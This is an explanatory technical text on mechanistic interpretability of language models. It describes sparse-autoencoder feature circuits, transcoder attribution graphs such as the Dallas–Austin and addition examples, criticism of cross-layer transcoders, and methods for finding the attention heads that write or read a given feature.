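If the full model scores 5, the fully ablated model 1 and the circuit 4, the faithfulness is 3/4. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out nodes that make the right answer less likely. *Completeness* measures whether the circuit has missed anything. It is the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, $M \setminus C$, and is ideally 0.

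Fewer than 100 nodes in the feature circuits accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Ablating a few feature nodes destroyed the behaviour, while destroying it through neurons required ablating hundreds. The comparison is not quite fair, because the feature circuits include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector and can hold far more information than one neuron. Performance fell severely when Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because features in the earliest layers respond to particular words, which may not recur in the test sentences.

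The circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause is small enough to label by hand. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect where the relative clause begins and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model uses it. Much of the same circuit handles agreement across prepositional phrases. This is a plausible explanation of how the model does the task, but the circuit's 86 nodes have a faithfulness of only 0.21, so they don't account for most of the behaviour.

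### Removing features from a classifier

A more practical test used a classifier that had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender, and largely did. Marks and colleagues found a circuit of 67 features for it. They looked at the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, and judged 55 features irrelevant to the task, such as those that promote female-associated language in women's biographies. Then they ablated these 55. The table gives accuracy in per cent on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses, where 50% for gender would be chance:

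| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features ablated, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with the balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The edited classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, even though the editing used no balanced labels. People could not do the same with neurons, because they could interpret almost none of them. Even neurons chosen with the help of the balanced data worked less well. This is good evidence that the features mattered to the classifier and that the human labels were roughly right, but it doesn't support the edges, since the procedure needs only the list of nodes.

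Marks and colleagues also automated the search. They grouped texts on which the model seemed to be doing something similar and found circuits for thousands of such groups. In one group, the model continues a sequence with the next number. The circuit for this group contained general features for succession and narrow ones that recognise patterns such as "A3 … A" and copy the 3. Evaluating so many circuits remained an open problem.

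### Why transcoders make MLPs traceable

Edges between SAE features hold only for the inputs on which they were measured. If one SAE describes an MLP's input and another its output, an earlier feature influences a later one through the MLP's neurons. Which neurons are active depends on the rest of the input. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine an experiment in which a feature for Polish surnames activates some feature after the MLP. The experiment would not show whether English surnames activate the later feature too, or whether Polish surnames always do.

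With transcoders, feature $i$ adds its decoder vector $d_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) to the residual stream at strength $z_i$, and a feature $j$ in a later transcoder takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector $e_j$ (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$). Before $j$'s ReLU, the direct contribution of feature $i$ at the same token is therefore

$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the prompt}} \cdot \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed}}.$$

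Suppose $d_i = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $e_j = (1, 0.5)$. The fixed weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$ is their dot product, 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Feature $i$ contributes 3 to feature $j$'s input on a prompt where its strength is 3, and nothing on a prompt where it is inactive, but the weight is 1 in both cases. This weight has the same role as a weight between two neurons in a simple network.

The same calculation works across tokens. If an attention head moves information from position $s$ to position $t$, the contribution becomes

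$$z_i(x_s)\, A_{t,s}\, (W_O W_V d_i) \cdot e_j,$$

where only the feature's strength and the attention weight $A_{t,s}$ depend on the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues build a circuit backwards with these formulas. They start from one feature, keep the earlier features and heads that contribute most to it, and repeat the calculation for each of those.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed this into a procedure for explaining a single next-token prediction (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). They worked with an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model released in 2024.

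The procedure begins with a cross-layer transcoder for all the MLPs together. Its features respond to the residual stream $x^\ell$ at one layer, but each has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k.$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The output $\hat{y}^\ell$ approximates the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$. Replacing the MLPs with these approximations gives a *replacement model*. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original model's prediction was wrong or had a probability above 80%.

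That is not close enough to explain a particular prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for one prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights, its layer normalisation denominators and the gaps between the real MLP outputs and the approximations, and hold all of these fixed. The gaps become error nodes, which feed into later nodes but have no inputs of their own. The local model's output matches the original's exactly, but only because these corrections are added, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Because attention is frozen, the graph also shows what a head moved but not why the head attended there.

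With these quantities fixed, the influence of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is linear:

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the likely next tokens. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ of the edge from $s$ to $t$ is the sum of all the direct paths from the decoder vectors of $s$ to the encoder vector of $t$, through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold.

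Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the edges' absolute values, rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix $N$. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the total over all paths is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I.$$

If feature Y supplies 60% of the input to an output token, and feature X supplies half of the input to Y, then X has an influence of 0.3 on the output through Y. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The method uses absolute values, so a node with a high score may either promote or suppress the output.

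Ameisen and colleagues report a *completeness score* for their graphs, which differs from the completeness of Marks and colleagues. It measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes the graph accounts for, rather than from errors and pruned nodes. One graph for an acronym scored 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.87 with 236.

The researchers then label the features and group those that do the same job on this prompt into *supernodes*. For instance, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so the three form one group. The team tried automatic methods, but none could replace grouping by hand, and the finished diagrams depend partly on judgement.

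### Checking a graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues change the strength of a group of features in the original model, often to a negative multiple of its initial value, and compare the effects with the graph.

Some agreement between the graph and the suppression experiments is almost automatic. Researchers calculate the altered MLP outputs once, up to a chosen layer, and hold them fixed so that the same change does not count twice. If the graph has a direct edge from $s$ to $t$, suppressing $s$ will then nearly always suppress $t$, because the experiment repeats the arithmetic that defined the edge. The real test is the effect further along, on the features that $t$ should influence and on the model's output.

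Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain of them.

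### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could do so by first identifying the state as Texas or by using a memorised link between the two cities.

The graph contains both routes. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming some capital. That group and the Texas features together activate features that promote "Austin". A shortcut runs alongside this route. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups and then intervened on the original model:

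| Intervention | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens; "name a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Name a capital" weakens; "Texas" hardly changes | "Austin" becomes less likely |
| Suppress "name a capital" | "Austin" features weaken | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | – | "Sacramento" |

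The California features came from a second prompt, which asks about the state containing Oakland. The swap is the most persuasive of these results because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce "Sacramento". The state features evidently help determine which capital the model names. The swap doesn't show that the model gets from state to capital in the same number of steps as the graph. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but they sometimes needed a stronger injection.

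The Dallas example was also chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Connections that hold for every input

The Dallas graph shows what the Texas features did on one prompt. To learn what they do in general, researchers have to return to the fixed part of the formula, which Ameisen and colleagues call a *virtual weight*. For a cross-layer transcoder, it is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the decoder vectors that the earlier feature uses in between:

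$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le k < \ell_t} d_s^{\,k}\Big) \cdot e_t.$$

These weights contain a lot of interference. One feature in the 18-layer model promotes the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights connect it to features with no clear relation to games. In a sample of 1,000 features, even the largest positive weights often connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Weights between such features probably never affect what the model does.

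One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) reduces a large weight to zero if the two features never occur together, and many more of the game feature's top connections then make sense. But it can rank a tiny weight near the top merely because the two features often occur together. It also misses inhibition, because if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active at the same time and their connection gets a value of zero even though it matters a great deal.

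Another remedy is to study a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues took the features active on 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found that they could interpret most of the connections between those features. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed into features for sums ending in 5, as do features for adding a number ending in 7 to one ending in 8.

Interventions on "36+59" mostly agreed with this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The work on addition also showed that feature labels can be unreliable. From ordinary text examples, the researchers had concluded that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it actually represented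 "6 plus 9".

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret SAE features from weights alone. They multiply a feature's encoder vector by the token embeddings to find the input tokens that would activate it, and its decoder vector by the output matrix to find the next tokens it promotes. They also multiply the decoder vector by the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads. They don't trace features through MLPs, so they describe a feature's nearest connections rather than a whole circuit.

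Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top tokens resemble one another in spelling and in the model's embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on few tokens. On average, 24% of the features in the language model Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B were semantic in the tokens they promoted, and these features were more common in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, the early features respond to coherent groups of input tokens and the late ones promote coherent groups of output tokens. Liu and Deng think the models differ because Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, while Llama uses two. The percentages depend on cut-offs they set at the median of one reference layer, so the pattern across layers is more informative than the totals.

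They checked these readings by ablation. Removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparable features without such a reading. Other features mainly affected attention in the next layer, and removing one changed the predicted attention between 9 and 2,161 times as much, at the median, as removing a comparable feature. A label based only on the texts that activate a feature can miss this effect on attention.

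### Tools and a test on a known mechanism

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that finds, displays and tests attribution graphs. It handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work. The user needs only a model, its transcoders and one prompt, whereas earlier tools required a dataset and a metric such as $m$. By default, the library traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number already covers 95% of the probability. People who don't write code can use it through the website Neuronpedia. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, applied transcoders to models that process images.

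The method is easier to test on a mechanism that people already understand. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features to the same task.

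The most influential features promoted large numbers, but some of them hardly depended on the starting year. One strongly promoted years above 60 whether the war began in 1711 or 1790. Others were extremely narrow, including one that contributed only when the starting year was 11. Another influential feature promoted small numbers, which is wrong for the task. An unexpected feature promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active on the "and" in "pros and cons", as though it represented opposites in general.

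Goodfire, an interpretability company, considers this a successful replication, though somewhat less clean than the original result. The replication shows that the method can find relevant features without the laborious experiments used in 2023. But the features look more like a collection of special cases than the neurons did. Goodfire selected them on a single prompt, and averaging over many prompts might have removed some of the odd ones.

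### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

Cross-layer transcoders shorten graphs, as intended. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues used ordinary transcoders and found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. This loses nothing if the seven features only keep one signal strong. But in the longer graph, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other. The shorter graph omits this interaction, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that the cross-layer version would be unfaithful if the original model works this way.

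*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, first posted in February 2026, argues that the training objective encourages such shortcuts. The demonstration uses a small hand-built network that determines whether two inputs $a$ and $b$ differ and two others, $c$ and $d$, differ as well. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which a pair can differ:

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

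Each input is 1 or −1, so at most one neuron per pair is active, with a value of 1. A neuron in the second layer adds up the four values, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if both pairs differ.

Ordinary transcoders recovered both steps. The cross-layer transcoder also reproduced every output perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure, it used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table of input combinations and supplied the second layer's output directly. Removing the second-layer neuron from the real network destroys the answer, yet anyone reading this circuit would conclude that the network needs only one step.

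The shortcut reduces the usual sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors when they are concatenated into one vector. Four vectors of length 1 have a joint length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, so one feature that writes to four layers incurs roughly half the penalty of four features that write to one layer each.

The evidence from real language models is less direct, since nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained similarly had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the two tools produced different graphs of how the model continues the text of the MIT software licence with "sell". In the ordinary transcoders' graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs contributed to the answer. Suppressing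 these features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph contained no such features and suggested pure memorisation. The suppression results are good evidence that the general features play a role, but they don't prove that the rest of the ordinary transcoders' graph is right.

Ordinary transcoders can be unfaithful too: they can match a layer's outputs but compute them by a different mechanism. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, illustrates this with a one-layer network that computes absolute values as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$.

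One reader of the February post replied that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying the toy network on values other than 1 and −1. The response was that this would be worth testing, but that two methods can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently, as repeated addition and long multiplication do.

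The post also proposed fixing this by penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to four layers adds as much to the penalty as using four features. Another reader had tried such a penalty on transcoders for the language model Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how the active features were spread across layers. Researchers can still check a particular graph by blocking what the earlier layer passes to the later one in the original model. If this disrupts the behaviour, the later layer was using an intermediate result, and a graph without that step is wrong.

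## How can a known feature lead to the attention heads that carry it?

An edge in an attribution graph sums the contributions of all the attention heads, so it doesn't show which heads carried a feature from one token to another. To find those heads, researchers can start from a behaviour and test each head's effect on it. They can also start from a known feature and calculate which heads produce or use it.

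### Starting from a behaviour

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

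GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. To test a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its output on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. They used a refinement called *path patching*, in which the replacement reaches only the later components they chose. This separates a head's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other heads. They looked first for the heads that affect the prediction directly, then for the heads that affect those, and so on backwards.

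Three heads in layers 9 and 10 promoted the right name the most. They attended mainly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59, and seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. To check this, Wang and colleagues took the vectors for many names from early in the model, passed them through each head's OV circuit and converted the results into token scores. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads *name movers*. Two other heads lowered the score of the name they attended to.

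Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that influence the name movers' queries, and patching these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The four heads get their information at the second "John", where earlier heads detect that the name has occurred before. Most of the information these earlier heads pass on is about the position of the first "John". Patching in a different position had at least 88% as much effect as patching the four later heads, while patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8% as much.

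The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including some that take over only after the name movers are ablated. With every other head fixed at its average output, the model kept 87% of the original score difference. But the circuit is incomplete, because removing the same heads from it and from the full model sometimes gave different results. In a search for the most damaging sets of heads, the gap reached 3.09, nearly the whole original effect. Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs untouched, although the model could not do the task without them.

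The circuit led to a correct prediction about the model's mistakes. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" too should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting another "John" instead had no such effect. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

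This kind of search describes one behaviour in detail, but it takes a lot of work. To study another behaviour, a researcher has to assemble another dataset, design suitable replacement sentences and patch all the heads again.

### Starting from a basketball feature

Joshua Batson, Brian Chen and Andy Jones described a shortcut in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), using the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Neel Nanda and colleagues had already studied prompts of this form with about 1,500 athletes. Batson, Chen and Jones used a single athlete and a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream at layer 9 of an 18-layer model. The autoencoder had about 256 times as many dictionary features as the stream has dimensions.

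They began by looking for the features at the token "Jordan" that make the model answer "basketball". For each feature $i$ they calculated an attribution score:

$$\text{attr}_i = a_i\, d_i \cdot \nabla_x L.$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's activation, $d_i$ is its decoder direction and $L$ is the model's score for "basketball" minus its score for "golf" at the end of the prompt. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how $L$ responds to small changes in the residual stream at "Jordan". If a feature has an activation of 4, and moving one unit in its direction raises $L$ by 0.5, its attribution is 2, so removing it should lower $L$ by about 2. Marks and colleagues used the same kind of linear estimate for their feature circuits. Without subtracting the score for "golf", a feature that promotes all sports equally would also rank high.

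One feature ranked clearly highest. The texts that activate it most contain words such as "layup", "half-court" and "point guard". So by layer 9 the vector at "Jordan" contains information about his sport. The researchers had found a basketball detector without collecting labelled examples. The same procedure found a baseball feature for Babe Ruth and a tennis feature for Serena Williams.

Unexpectedly, some features that respond to the ends of names, such as "Priest" in "Judas Priest", had high attributions for "Jordan" and "Ruth" but not for "Williams". One explanation was that the model associates tennis with the first name "Serena" alone but relies on the full name to identify the sport of the other two athletes. The researchers tested this by changing the surnames of a few athletes to "Smith". The model still gave the same sport when the "Judas Priest" feature had a low attribution for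 the original name, but its predictions got worse when the attribution was high.

To find heads that use the basketball feature, they passed its direction through each head's OV circuit and compared the resulting scores for the two sports:

$$(u_{\text{basketball}} - u_{\text{golf}}) \cdot \text{norm}(W_O W_V\, d_i).$$

The vectors $u$ are the rows of the output matrix $W_U$ for the two words, and "norm" is the model's final layer normalisation. This calculation uses only the weights and the direction, so it needs no further prompts. Many heads in many layers had high scores, and the top five were in layers 11, 13 and 14. The words they promoted most included "basket" and "NBA". The same heads promoted baseball words when given the baseball direction and tennis words when given the tennis direction.

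The same heads served all three sports, which suggests that they retrieve an athlete's sport, whichever sport it is. This agrees with earlier work by Nanda and colleagues, who found a head that extracts the sport, and with research by Bilal Chughtai and colleagues, who found many heads that retrieve facts about a subject and whose outputs add up to the right answer.

The head scores measure what a head would write if it attended to "Jordan", but not whether it attends there. Ablating the heads would have settled whether the model relies on them, but the note reports no ablations. Anthropic asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

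Wang and colleagues tested every head, so they would have found an important one whatever information it carried. But a search that starts from a feature can find only the heads connected to features already identified. Much of the indirect-object circuit depended on information about position, and nobody would have known to start there.

### Heads that write a feature and heads that read it

The heads in layers 11 to 14 *read* the basketball feature, meaning they take it from the residual stream and turn it into something else. Heads at or before layer 9 may have helped to *write* it, but the note doesn't include a search for them. Finding heads that write a feature requires a different formula from finding heads that read it.

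These formulas use both vectors of a dictionary feature, the encoder vector $e_i$ and the decoder vector $d_i$, which Liu and Deng also treat as a pair. To find the heads that write feature $i$ at position $t$, a researcher can take the dot product of each head's output with the encoder vector:

$$\text{write}_{r} = e_i \cdot \text{head}_r(h)_t.$$

This is the part of the feature's input that comes directly from head $r$. To find the heads that read the feature, the researcher passes the decoder vector through each OV circuit:

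$$\text{read}_{r} = m \cdot W_O W_V\, d_i.$$

The vector $m$ represents the effect of interest and can be either the difference between two word vectors, as in the basketball example, or the encoder vector of a later feature. When $m$ is an encoder vector, the score is the fixed part of Dunefsky and colleagues' formula for tracing features across tokens. A feature can also affect where a head attends, but that effect depends on the head's query and key matrices instead.

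A head can have a high score on one formula and zero on the other. Suppose the basketball feature's encoder and decoder directions are both (1, 0, 0), and the direction (0, 0, 1) makes the word "basketball" more likely. A head that turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 2) has a reading score of 2, but its writing score is zero because its output has no component along (1, 0, 0). Comparing only the heads' outputs with the basketball direction would miss this head.

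In an ordinary model, many heads may read the same feature. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) avoids some of this difficulty by using a model with sparse attention. In an attribution graph from the paper, five attention connections in late layers carry 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small".

Researchers also have a choice of writing scores. They can measure a head's contribution, which is the dot product above, or the cosine similarity between the head's output and the feature's direction, which ignores the length of the output. For a feature with direction (1, 0, 0), the two measures can rank a pair of heads in opposite orders:

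| What the head writes | Length | Cosine similarity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |

The head that writes only this feature has the higher cosine, although the other head supplies 3 of the 3.2 units. Both rankings are valid, because a high cosine suggests that a head is specialised, while a high contribution suggests that the feature depends on it. Ablating the head with the larger contribution would remove nearly all of the feature, but it would also remove 4 units of other output.

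In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) used the contribution score with a known neuron instead of a dictionary feature. They chose neurons in the last five layers of GPT-2 Large whose output weights strongly promote one word. For each neuron, they found the 20 of 10,000 texts that activated it most. They scored each head by taking the dot product of its output with the neuron's input weights, and counted the head as active on a text if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average.

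Some heads activated a neuron only in certain contexts. One head activated the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as". One head activated the neuron for "number" in rankings ("peaked at number one"), and another activated it in identification ("passport number"). An average score over all texts would hide this difference, showing only that both heads write the same feature.

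To see how general such patterns were, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the contexts in which each head was active, then use the description to predict whether it would be active on new texts. The average score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the clear examples are not typical. Ablating a head lowered the probability of the word more on texts where the head was active than on others. The difference was statistically significant, but the effect was small, perhaps because other heads do similar work.

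Researchers can also rank heads without relying on one feature direction. *Head Pursuit* (2025) starts from a list of words related to a concept and measures how much of the variation in a head's output those words' directions explain. It tests the top heads by reversing the sign of their outputs and comparing the effect with that of doing the same to random heads from the same layers. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ranks heads by whether their outputs are more alike for prompts that share an abstract pattern than for prompts that don't. A high rank here doesn't prove that the model uses the head for the pattern.

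### Five heads for French

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, turned the cosine similarity into a general method for finding heads. They begin with a vector $v_c$ for a concept $c$ and a set $D$ of texts that express it. The score of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ is the average similarity between its output $a_{\ell,h}(p)$ on each text $p$ and the vector:

$$\text{score}(\ell,h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} \cos\big(a_{\ell,h}(p),\, v_c\big).$$

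The method keeps the $K$ heads with the highest scores. It needs only one forward pass per text, and the vector can come from an SAE, a difference of means or the output matrix.

Su and colleagues ran their SAE experiments on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small chat model with 208 heads, using features for "dog", "San Francisco", "yelling" and "French". For each feature, they used its decoder direction as the vector and about 100 texts that activated it to more than 80% of its maximum. Five heads stood out clearly for each feature, so they set $K$ to 5. The heads for "French" were all in the later layers, which fits earlier evidence that multilingual models determine the language of their answer late. They repeated the search on the model from before its chat training and found the same heads for every concept, except for one of the five for "yelling".

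To test the heads, they multiplied the outputs of the chosen set $M$ by a number $s$ and left everything else in the layer as it was:

$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \sum_{h \notin M} a_{\ell,h} + s\sum_{h \in M} a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell.$$

Here $r_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP. Setting $s = -1$ reverses the sign of the heads' output. On 3,188 questions in French, this reduced the share of answers in French from 85.35% to 1.66%. Steering with the SAE direction itself reduced it to 3.98% at best, and that required a search for the right strength.

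Both methods nearly eliminated French answers, so the gap between them is small. Reversing only five of the 208 heads was enough, which is strong evidence that these heads affect the language of the answer. It is weaker evidence that they are "French heads", because reversing a head reverses everything it writes.

Reversing the five San Francisco heads removed three other Californian cities from the model's answer as well as San Francisco. When asked for five cities in California, the model normally lists Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego, Sacramento and San Jose. With the heads reversed, it listed New York City, London, Chicago, Los Angeles and San Antonio. Su and colleagues suspect that the SAE feature was too coarse and represented more than its label suggests. The feature could also be precise and the heads less so, since each head writes many features. This experiment cannot distinguish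 between the two explanations.

The other examples were similar. Reversing the "dog" heads made the model name the hummingbird as the best-known animal that barks. Multiplying the heads' outputs by 10,000 instead made the model repeat the concept over and over. These examples are single prompts, and only the French result was measured over many questions.

Su and colleagues also tried a more abstract concept, mathematical reasoning. They had no SAE feature for it, so they averaged the model's activations on 100 school maths problems and again chose five heads. Amplifying these heads by a factor of 1.4 raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on such problems from 84.61% to 85.44%, and a factor of 1.2 raised Gemma-7B's from 54.36% to 56.71%. The gains are small, and the researchers found the two factors by trying several. They also took the average without a contrasting set of texts, so it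 includes whatever else the problems have in common, such as their format. Su and colleagues report effects on chat models' refusals as well.

A high score doesn't show that a head produced the feature. An SAE describes the activations at one layer, but the search compares the feature's direction with heads in all 26 layers. A head after the SAE's layer can write in the same direction, but it can't have contributed to the feature that the SAE measured. Su and colleagues say that their method doesn't establish causes by itself, and that the chosen set may include unnecessary heads or omit necessary ones.

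A ranking will also always have a top five, even if no head is specialised. In a vision transformer, a model that classifies images, Su and colleagues found three heads for each label, and reversing those heads could bring accuracy on that label down to zero. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that contributions to a vision transformer's classification were barely more concentrated in real heads than in random groups of dimensions. Both results can be true, because a label can depend on three heads even if most of what matters for classification is spread across many.

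### Which head supplied a feature?

An SAE trained on the residual stream doesn't directly show where a feature came from, because the stream is the sum of all the components' outputs. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used the attention heads' outputs before the model adds them together. They concatenated the output vectors of all the heads in a layer, just before the multiplication by $W_O$, and trained one SAE on the result.

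Each decoder vector $d_i$ then consists of one slice per head. The length of a slice shows how much of the feature comes from that head, so the share of head $k$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}.$$

If a layer has three heads and the slices have lengths 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the first head's share is 60%. This is a general tendency, calculated from the SAE's weights. For a particular prompt, one can split up the feature's input before the ReLU, leaving out the bias:

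$$w_i \cdot z = w_{i,1} \cdot z_1 + w_{i,2} \cdot z_2 + \dots$$

Here $w_i$ is the feature's encoder vector, $w_{i,k}$ is its slice for head $k$, and $z_k$ is the output of head $k$. Each $z_k$ is a weighted sum over the tokens the head attended to, so the same calculation also shows which tokens the information came from.

Kissane and colleagues trained such an SAE for every layer of GPT-2 small and judged about 80% of a random sample of features interpretable. For each of the 144 heads, they then examined the ten features with the largest share from that head. Heads in the first four layers mostly supplied features for single words, word pairs and syntax. Heads in the middle layers supplied features for more abstract patterns, such as phrases that give a justification, and those in the last layer again supplied mainly grammatical features. Most heads supplied several unrelated kinds of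 feature.

The features helped explain why GPT-2 small has several *induction heads*, which seem redundant. An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, the head attends to "B" and makes "B" more likely to come next. Layer 5 has two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5. The features from head 5.1 mostly responded to longer repetitions, in which at least two tokens in a row had matched.

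This suggested a test that didn't need the SAE. Kissane and colleagues gave the model random repeated sequences and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that should come next. When only one token had matched, head 5.5 gave that next token a weight of about 0.7, while head 5.1 gave it less than 0.3. When two or more had matched, head 5.1's weight rose above 0.7. The researchers also took ordinary text with longer repetitions and changed one token so that only one match remained. Head 5.1's average weight fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5.5's was still 0.43.

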